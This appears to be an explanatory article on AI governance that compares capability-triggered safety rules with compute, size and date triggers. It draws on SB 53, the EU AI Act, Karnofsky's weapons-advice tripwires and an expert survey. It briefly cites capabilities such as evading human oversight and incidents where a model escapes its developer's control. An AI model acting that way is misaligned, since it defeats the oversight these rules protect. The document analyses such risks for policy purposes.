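# Government readiness for advanced AI and safety rules triggered by capability

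## What a capability trigger is and what governments need in order to use one

A capability trigger is a rule that brings a safety duty into force when an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches a stated level of ability. For example, a law might require a developer to strictly control who can use a model once the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Most regulation instead takes effect on a date that legislators picked or once a company passes a certain size. Some researchers, companies and lawmakers prefer a capability trigger because nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so a date that looks sensible today may be years too early or too late.

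The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes only models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Developers increasingly run frontier models as autonomous systems, or AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Turning a model into an agent can be quick. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues noted in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that people had soon adapted GPT-4, an OpenAI model with no autonomy of its own, to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments. What a model can do therefore depends partly on what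 people attach to it after training, which complicates any rule based on capability.

### The five parts of a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to anyone for whom a chosen quantity exceeds a set value. This definition covers two parts of a trigger, the quantity and the value. A working rule also needs someone to measure the quantity, a duty that applies when it exceeds the value, and a provision for what happens if it later no longer does.

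California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, has all five. It uses two quantities, the computation used to train a model and the developer's revenue, and sets the levels at 10^26 operations and $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The developer measures both. A developer above both levels must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of its models. If revenue drops below $500 million, the heavier duties lapse the next year. The computation condition cannot lapse, because a training run that has passed 10^26 operations stays above that level.

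Whether a rule has any effect can depend on who does the measuring. The California report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether it applied to them, and few visibly complied. Outsiders with access to a model can check test results by repeating the test, but training computation is harder for them to check without some view of the data centres.

Designers of capability triggers give the least attention to when the requirements should lapse. Bengio and colleagues wanted requirements to relax if progress slows. More recently, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and keep each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Requirements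 can also lapse because of how a rule defines its scope. If "frontier" means within a year of the best model, a model that stays the same drops out of scope as its rivals improve, and the duties attached to it end even though it is exactly as dangerous as before.

### Date, computation, size, capability and risk

A date trigger depends only on the calendar, so nobody can dispute whether it has been met. The European Union's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the rules once the supporting standards and guidelines were ready, with two later dates as a backstop. Legislators rejected the condition and kept the two later dates, hoping for more clarity and predictability, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus'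 deal*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The rejected condition concerned standards and guidelines rather than AI capability, but the episode suggests that legislators may prefer a date companies can plan around to a more flexible trigger.

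A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. The best-known example is in the EU's AI Act. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a developer above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The EU's legal trigger is therefore capability, with training compute serving as the initial test in most cases.

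Training computation is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a loose guide to danger. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation. Running a model for longer can also make it more capable, yet *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the regimes it surveyed attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are, but widely agreed that nobody should rely on them alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. The California report reached much the same view and would use them, if at all, as an easy first filter.

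Size triggers apply rules to companies above a certain size, such as California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, which is meant to spare small firms the paperwork. Size alone is a poor trigger for AI rules. The California report observes that leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI may be small by headcount, that the Chinese company DeepSeek built an influential model as a small entity, and that a size rule could cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying AI out. SB 53 avoids that last problem by applying the revenue threshold only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. It does not address small companies with dangerous models, which may need further legislation according to the statute's findings. A related option is to count users, as the EU does for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

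A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the point where a model could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model reached that level, the company was to upgrade its safeguards to a higher standard. A promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X is called an if-then commitment, and the document that collects a company's promises is its frontier safety policy. Making thresholds precise is a recurring difficulty. The same evaluation found that Anthropic's policy defined a higher threshold, a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", fairly exactly in numbers but didn't indicate how the company would measure it. California law now requires large developers to describe how they define and assess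 capability thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds.

A capability trigger is also difficult to time, because a developer knows its computation budget before training but learns the model's test results only afterwards. The trigger therefore cannot easily govern the training run that produces the capability. Either the duty starts once the model exists, or somebody has to forecast what the next model will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues asked for the second approach, in which developers would identify the risks of next-generation systems and deal with them before taking any high-risk step.

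Risk thresholds go straight to the harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the form such a rule could take: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Written out, the condition is

P(damage of X with the system) − P(damage of X without it) ≤ Y.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals have a 4% chance of causing a billion dollars of damage in a year without the system and a 6% chance with it. That is an increase of two points, so if Y is one point, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the system back. If banks repair the flaws the system would have exploited and the 6% falls to 4.5%, the increase is only half a point, and the same system passes. Under a capability threshold, the result would be the same before and after the repairs,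 because such a threshold doesn't account for conditions outside the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of capability thresholds.

Risk thresholds are difficult to use because the probabilities are hard to estimate. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that AI lacks both the records and the understanding. It treats capability thresholds as a workable compromise, because capability is more closely related to danger than computation is and easier to measure than risk. Some companies use thresholds that combine elements of capability and risk. Meta, for example, sets its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to particular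 scenarios that could end in catastrophe.

### How the idea entered policy

Companies began publishing frontier safety policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. A month later, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper by Bengio, Hinton and other well-known researchers, brought the idea to a wider audience. It called for national and international safety standards "that depend on model capabilities". It also called for governments to be ready to pause development in response to worrying capabilities, and for companies to make if-then commitments to cover the time until regulation arrived.

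The version published in *Science* on 20 May 2024 called for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", a phrase absent from the 2023 text. It also added a power to halt deployment to the earlier proposal for a power to pause development. The 2023 paper had asked for regulators to have access before deployment, while the *Science* version asked for outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development.

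The next day, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them, as Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* summarises. On 22 May, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the capabilities they had in mind, including helping non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. China attended but is not among the signatories. Under the company promises, each developer chooses the quantity and the level, and describes the steps it will take. A government that wants its own trigger must be able to do all of this itself.

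### Five capacities

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists many things governments should require, fund or be able to do. Together, five capacities drawn from that list make a fair test of whether a state could operate a capability trigger.

A government needs detailed information about how frontier AI is being developed. The paper calls for whistleblower protections, incident reporting, registration of key facts about frontier systems and their training data, and monitoring of supercomputer use. External auditors would work on the developer's premises, inspect the model's internals and train it further to find out what it could be made to do. Rules that only require a company to report its own loosely specified tests shortly before release fall well short of this. Those reports also come late, because a developer can use a model internally before releasing it.

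Access to a model is of limited use to a government without experts who can test it. If only the developer can tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, the developer in effect decides whether the law applies. Bengio and colleagues doubted that governments could build the necessary expertise quickly, so they proposed shifting the burden of proof to the developer. The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system's risk stays within a set limit. Governments would have less work to do but would still need experts who can find flaws in a safety case. Bengio and colleagues also expect governments to carry out independent evaluations.

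Someone also has to set the thresholds and keep them current. The paper makes governments responsible for setting risk thresholds and warns against inflexible laws that soon go out of date. The California report adds that a government should be able to replace the metric as well as the number. Legal systems differ in how easily they allow such changes. In the EU, the Commission can amend the AI Act's compute figure through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the law already gives it. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change them.

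The fourth capacity is the power to order a restriction or a halt. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit their autonomy in key social roles, stop their development and deployment, control access to them, and require security that could withstand state hackers. These measures would last until adequate protections were ready. Most of SB 53 imposes a duty to publish a report, which is a much weaker consequence for crossing a capability threshold.

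The last capacity is a rehearsed emergency plan. This is an inference from the paper, which calls for institutions that can act fast and governance that prepares society for sudden breakthroughs, but does not explicitly call for such a plan. An automatic trigger may take effect on a weekend, because of one surprising test result that the developer disputes. Officials would need to know beforehand who confirms the result, who has the authority to sign an order, which other governments to call, and what the company must do with copies of the model that are already running. They can set out the answers in a written plan, and an exercise is the easiest way to find out whether those answers work.

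## The case for rules that switch on when AI reaches a set capability

People who expect AI to match the best human researchers next year and people who expect that to take decades will struggle to agree on a start date for a law. Bengio and colleagues proposed capability triggers largely to get around this problem. They acknowledged that the systems of 2024 lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long developers would take to supply them. They still asked governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical domains within that decade or the next. Because they thought being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, they wanted governments to act before anyone had settled the question.

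A capability trigger gives legislators who think the danger is remote a rule that costs little if they are right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of safeguards would cost developers $1 billion a year. One legislator sees an 80% chance that models will reach the dangerous capability within five years, and another sees a 5% chance. If the law starts on a fixed date, developers pay the $1 billion either way, and the second legislator thinks the money will almost certainly buy nothing. With a trigger, the second legislator expects developers to pay for testing, and sees only a 5% chance that they will have to pay for the safeguards as well. The first legislator still gets the safeguards if models reach the capability. Both can vote for the rule without agreeing on the forecast. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, also argued in a 2024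 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that people who doubt a capability is coming can expect the commitment to involve little more than running tests.

Legislators can pass a rule that takes effect at a set capability without deciding when AI will reach it, and disagreement about that timing is as wide as ever. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Shortly before, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Eleven days after the update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the length of task AI can handle in real work, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

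Rules triggered by capability still require people to agree on what is dangerous, which weakens them as a compromise. Someone who thinks a model's advice on pathogens adds little to what a good library offers will object to the safeguards whenever they start. So will someone who expects the capability tests to raise false alarms.

Bengio and colleagues also gave too little detail on how requirements would relax if progress slows. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests a mechanism based on Basel III, the international banking rules under which banks build up extra capital in good times. Requirements on the leading developers would tighten when capabilities surge and loosen in calmer periods. The trigger would be how fast a sector-wide measure had recently changed, supplemented by faster signals such as a model crossing a level that its developer had declared in advance on a dangerous-capability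 test. This seems sensible for duties such as regular testing, since results go out of date sooner when progress is fast. It would be a mistake for safeguards on a model that can already help someone build a weapon, because slower progress doesn't make that model safer. Those safeguards should be lifted only when people learn that the model is harmless or when outside defences improve. LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects governments to gain that confidence about some systems over time, but it warned California that legislators tend to leave out updating mechanisms unless somebody pushes for them.

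### How a fixed date goes wrong

When a capability-based rule should take effect depends heavily on the pace of AI progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Suppose a duty should apply once models can complete 40-hour tasks, about a working week, and that they can now complete 1-hour tasks. (Real models passed one hour some time ago, but the round number keeps the arithmetic simple.) Going from 1 to 40 takes log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 doublings, so the wait is 5.3 times the doubling time. Suppose also that legislators don't know the doubling time and choose a date 36 months ahead.

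| Time for the horizon to double | Months until 40-hour tasks | A law dated 36 months ahead starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 21 | 15 months late |
| 7 months | 37 | 1 month early |
| 12 months | 64 | 28 months early |

The middle row is there because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Legislators who extrapolated that trend would have had good reason to choose 36 months, but if progress then sped up to a doubling every four months, their law would still have come more than a year late. Specialists also underestimate how fast AI improves. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts for software engineering that felt "much too conservative" a month after they were made.

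Starting early also has drawbacks. Developers would spend 28 months paying for safeguards against something their models could not yet do, and legislators might well repeal the law before it was needed.

A capability trigger would start the duty at 40 hours in every row if the horizon is measured correctly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift measured horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would put the trigger off by about 5 months if the horizon doubles every four months, 8 if it doubles every seven and 14 if it doubles every twelve. Even with an error that large, the trigger would be closer to the right time than the date at the fastest and slowest of these rates, but not at the middle rate, where the date is only a month early.

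### Why the developer has to make the case

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting, or after someone gives it better tools. Bengio and colleagues described the tests of 2024 as spot-checks and attempted demonstrations. If a duty applied only after a regulator had proved a model dangerous, any dangerous ability the tests missed would be treated as safe.

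Under the proposed rules, developers would bear the burden of proving that their systems are safe. In a safety case, a developer would identify the hazards, describe its safeguards, model the possible outcomes and make claims that evidence could refute. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already work this way. The government would hold the developer liable if its claims later proved false.

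Safety cases also fit the political bargain. A developer with a weak model can write a short one arguing that the model cannot do the harmful thing. As models improve, that argument stops working, and the developer has to show that its safeguards would prevent the harm, which is much harder. The burden therefore rises with capability even if legislators set the threshold slightly wrong.

One worry is that developers cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability either, because they use the same imperfect tests. A strict regulator could therefore reject every safety case, and a lax one could accept anything. Bengio and colleagues answered that decisions that depend on a model staying below a red line need large safety margins, which can shrink as tests improve. That is reasonable, but it makes the system's strictness depend on how large a margin somebody chooses. They also asked major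 companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety problems, including better tests.

### A trigger for weapons advice

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer works through one if-then commitment in detail. The commitment addresses the danger that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the necessary expertise, and very few of those want to use it for mass murder. A widely available model with the same expertise would remove the protection that comes from so few people having it.

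Karnofsky calls the capability that activates the commitment a tripwire. In this example, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, roughly $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may deploy a model with this capability only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to be able to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store such a model, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

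The ideal test would be to ask ordinary people to build a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and count how many succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could play the part of a future model and advise volunteers over a messaging app, which would show where advice helps most and supply material for quicker tests. The easiest option is to ask the model questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that does well may still be far from the tripwire, so easy tests stop being informative once models start to pass them.

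In the follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposes "limit evals" for that stage. These are the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes, no other practical test could provide reassurance, so the developer should act as though the model may have the capability.

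The same paper sets five criteria for choosing tripwires. The capability must fit a plausible account of how harm would occur. The potential damage must be very high, which Karnofsky puts at a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. The safeguards must be hard to put in place, since developers can adopt easy ones now. The description of the capability must be precise enough to guide a limit eval. Finally, it must be plausible that the capability could emerge soon.

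Weapons advice meets all five criteria. Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars, and neither reliable refusals nor strong security for model weights is easy to achieve. Fraud falls short because, although a model very good at it could do real damage, early incidents would probably lead banks to improve their detection before losses became catastrophic.

Karnofsky settles on six candidate tripwires: basic weapons advice, help for state weapons programmes, mass persuasion, two kinds of cyber capability, and the automation of AI research. He acknowledges that the case for the cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some of the others. On the automation of AI research, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

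### Deriving the threshold from an acceptable risk

Karnofsky offers the 10% figure only as an example, and a regulator would need a reason to choose it over 1% or 50%. Koessler and colleagues propose working backwards from harm. Regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable. They or the developers then build a risk model, which traces how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm. Finally, they identify the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

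A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Let N be the number of people who seriously try to make a biological weapon each year, a the share of them who can get the AI model's help, and Δp the amount by which that help raises each person's chance of success. The expected number of extra attacks per year is then

N × a × Δp.

Suppose regulators will accept 0.001 extra attacks a year, or one per thousand years, and that ten people a year attempt one. Without safeguards, all of them can get the model's help, so a, the share who get help, is 1. The capability threshold is then a Δp, or increase in each person's chance of success, of 0.0001, a hundredth of a percentage point. If a much stronger model raises that chance by ten percentage points, a cannot exceed 0.001, so the safeguards must deny help to at least 999 of every 1,000 people who seek it. The calculation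 therefore gives both parts of an if-then rule, the capability that triggers it and the strength of the safeguards it requires.

The answer also depends heavily on how often people attempt an attack. If only one person a century tried, an unprotected model could add ten percentage points and still be within the limit. Companies know what their models can do, but governments have the intelligence on who might attack and how capable they are, so neither can complete the calculation alone. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting thresholds seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict.

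Choosing the acceptable risk is no easier. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in other industries and countries range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. Setting risk thresholds is still useful because it puts different dangers on the same scale. Without them, a company might set a cyber threshold that allows a hundred times as much risk as its biological one, and nobody would notice. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after seeing its results that the risk was acceptable. The company can still produce a conveniently low estimate, so Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge each stage of an attack.

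### What experts think of thresholds

In September and October 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asked specialists what thresholds should measure, who should set and check them, and what should happen when a system exceeds one. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, they invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. Respondents rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

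Survey respondents favored capability thresholds, giving them a mean score of 1.13, compared with 0.28 for compute thresholds. Support fell as the consequences became more severe. Respondents agreed that crossing a capability threshold should lead to extra safeguards (1.23) and a report to an independent public body (1.16). They were much less supportive of using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.50), which was among the most divisive statements in the survey. Support for a pause rose to 0.83 for cases where the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, the condition in Karnofsky's design.

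Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and least that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). They also opposed governments setting them alone (−0.42), preferring panels that included both. Respondents from the private sector were less supportive of outside involvement, rating the report to an independent body at 0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. They were also roughly neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which others favoured.

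Two answers should trouble supporters of capability triggers. Respondents agreed that the limits of current tests make it hard to set and evaluate capability thresholds, which are the "if" in an if-then rule (1.21). They also agreed that it is unclear which safeguards, the "then" in the rule, would be adequate at a given level of capability (1.13).

The survey is better evidence about how to design thresholds than about whether to have them. It included no direct question about whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, and the survey report acknowledges that the questions may have implied that they are.

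### Whether the trigger comes too late

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the most serious objection to capability-based rules. The paper accepts that they would be more direct than rules based on training compute, but notes that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then it may have caused serious harm, or someone may have stolen it. The paper therefore proposes tying regulation to training compute.

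Only the duties in such a rule have to wait for the trigger. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to immediately build the capacity to license, restrict and halt AI development, whatever the pace of progress. Writing the rule early also gives companies something to plan for. Karnofsky's primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time.

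Without rules set in advance, governments have to improvise. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable because of a vulnerability whose seriousness is in dispute. LawAI objected that the government had apparently been caught by surprise, had relied on powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, and had given the company no due process. It took no position on whether the decision was wise.

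Another part of the answer is to set the trigger below the dangerous level. Karnofsky calls the gap a buffer. The earlier example shows how large it has to be. If danger begins at a horizon of H hours, safeguards take L months to build and the horizon doubles every D months, preparation has to start at

H ÷ 2^(L/D) hours.

With a danger level of 40 hours and safeguards that take a year, the rules would need to switch on at 5 hours if the horizon doubles every four months and at 20 hours if it doubles every twelve. So the size of the buffer depends on the speed of progress, which nobody knows. A cautious legislator would choose 5 hours. If progress turned out to be slow, preparation would then begin 36 months before the danger, two years sooner than necessary.

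A fixed date would waste more time than the early trigger. To be safe in the fast case, legislators would have to start preparing about 9 months from now, which would be about 43 months earlier than necessary in the slow case. The early trigger wastes less time because part of the uncertainty is gone by the time models reach 5 hours, but its advantage is smaller than supporters of capability triggers sometimes imply.

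A buffer cannot protect a model from theft while its developer is still training and testing it, so the objectors are right that some requirement has to apply before training, and compute is the practical trigger. Koessler and colleagues would use a compute threshold as a first filter that brings closer scrutiny and precautionary security, while the capability threshold would trigger the more demanding safeguards. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball also takes a gradual approach to capability, defining a developer's safety framework as a document containing capability thresholds, staged safeguards and criteria for pausing training or deployment.

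The hardest case is a sudden jump, in which one model manages 4-hour tasks and its successor manages 40-hour ones. No buffer would give a year's warning of that, so the developer would have to delay the new model's release until the safeguards were ready. Karnofsky's commitment requires this delay, but the primer also allows for an escape clause in early voluntary versions. Under that clause, a company could stop complying if a rival that had made no such commitment was close to building something more capable. In a close race, the clause would apply just when the delay mattered most, which is why Karnofsky thought the system would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

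## The case for fixed dates and simple size thresholds

A company planning a new model knows how much computing it has budgeted for, what it earned last year and when a law starts, but it can only guess what the model will be able to do. Supporters of fixed dates and size thresholds therefore want legal duties to depend on facts a company can look up. The company then knows its obligations before it spends the money, and a court can easily tell whether it ignored them.

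California has written this preference into law. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the Department of Technology's yearly review to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Capability thresholds do poorly on all three criteria.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a capability trigger may also give developers a reason not to investigate or disclose dangerous capabilities, since those capabilities would bring them under the law. The public could then know less about the dangers, because it still relies on developers for much of what it knows about these capabilities. Size thresholds don't create the same incentive, because a company cannot reduce its computation or revenue by declining to measure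 them.

### How developers count training compute

For most large language models, the number of operations in the first stage of training is roughly

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. With 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 in California's law.

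Developers can calculate the same figure from their hardware. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and that training keeps them busy 40% of the time. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 145 days. A company has to plan ahead to reserve that many chips for five months. According to Pinsent Masons, the recitals of the EU's AI Act similarly reason that because training takes considerable planning, developers should know before the model is finished that they will cross the threshold. The Act gives them two weeks from when they know this to notify the European Commission.

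Later stages of training complicate the count because SB 53 includes the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If these stages made up 10% of the total in the example above, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^26 operations and the law would cover the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that industry observers put the share at 10% to 20%, and that many expected it to grow.

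Other questions have no obvious answer. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and the law has to specify whether the computation spent on writing counts. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, repeating some of the work. A model that keeps learning after release has no clear end to its training. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will answer such questions differently, leaving a model covered in one state but not in another, and that companies will arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

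Arnold and Bernardo (2025) are less concerned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI's comments on that draft. They argue that computation differs between models by factors of ten, so most developers will know which side of the threshold they are on however the details are settled. This is probably right for most companies, but it doesn't help with a developer that is trying to finish just under the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25.

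### What triggers duties in the EU and three US states

Four laws now attach duties to training compute.

| Law | Condition | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 2 August 2025 | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model, report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
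| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 1 January 2027 | File disclosures, report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties for large developers | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | File disclosures, report incidents, publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit |

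The EU's trigger is the most flexible. The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to the AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 51. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

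The Commission can update the compute figure and also add benchmarks and indicators to the trigger. The EU could therefore tie the trigger more closely to capability without passing a new law. For now the trigger relies mainly on compute, which also serves as a rough spending threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros.

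SB 53 can apply before a model exists, because it covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Every such developer must publish basic information about a new model when releasing it, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a model that has escaped its developer's control and theft of model weights that leads to injury. The civil penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales.

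The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Before that version took effect, lawmakers replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

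*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois used the same template and added the first audit requirement of its kind in the United States. A developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. Wilson Sonsini notes that the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Combining a date with a size threshold gives existing companies a deadline they can plan for and gives companies that grow later 90 days' notice.

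None of the three state laws prohibits training or releasing a model because it used too much computation. Developers that cross the threshold mostly have to produce more documents, which is a large part of the case for a crude trigger. If the threshold covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer writes an unnecessary report, which is much less serious than a mistaken ban.

### How the EU moved its own deadline

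The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems because they depended on technical standards, setting out how companies can comply, that did not yet exist. According to the Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them.

Legislators rejected a conditional start that, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*, would have depended on the availability of standards and support tools. Once the Commission confirmed they were available, companies would have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve months for systems inside products. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which delayed the rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for systems inside products, whose original deadline was August 2027.

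For eight months, companies had to prepare for a legal deadline while expecting legislators to change it. The Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and the change appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline for stand-alone systems. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* says it came "at the very last minute". The delay benefited firms that had gambled on it and left those that had paid to be ready on time with little for their money.

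So a date is only as certain as legislators' willingness to keep it. They will be tempted to move it whenever something the law depends on is late, but moving it doesn't speed up the standards. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, legislators will face the same choice again. By contrast, the EU's compute-based duties relied on a number that developers already had, and they applied from 2 August 2025 as planned.

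The rejected proposal suggests a way to combine a capability trigger with a date. A law could require safeguards when a model reaches a stated capability or on a backstop date, whichever comes first. Companies would know the latest possible start, and the law would eventually cover a dangerous capability that the tests missed. But a backstop could make the law harder to pass. Legislators who think the capability is decades away could vote for a pure capability trigger because they expect it to cost little, and a backstop would remove that reason.

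### Using compute to choose which models to test

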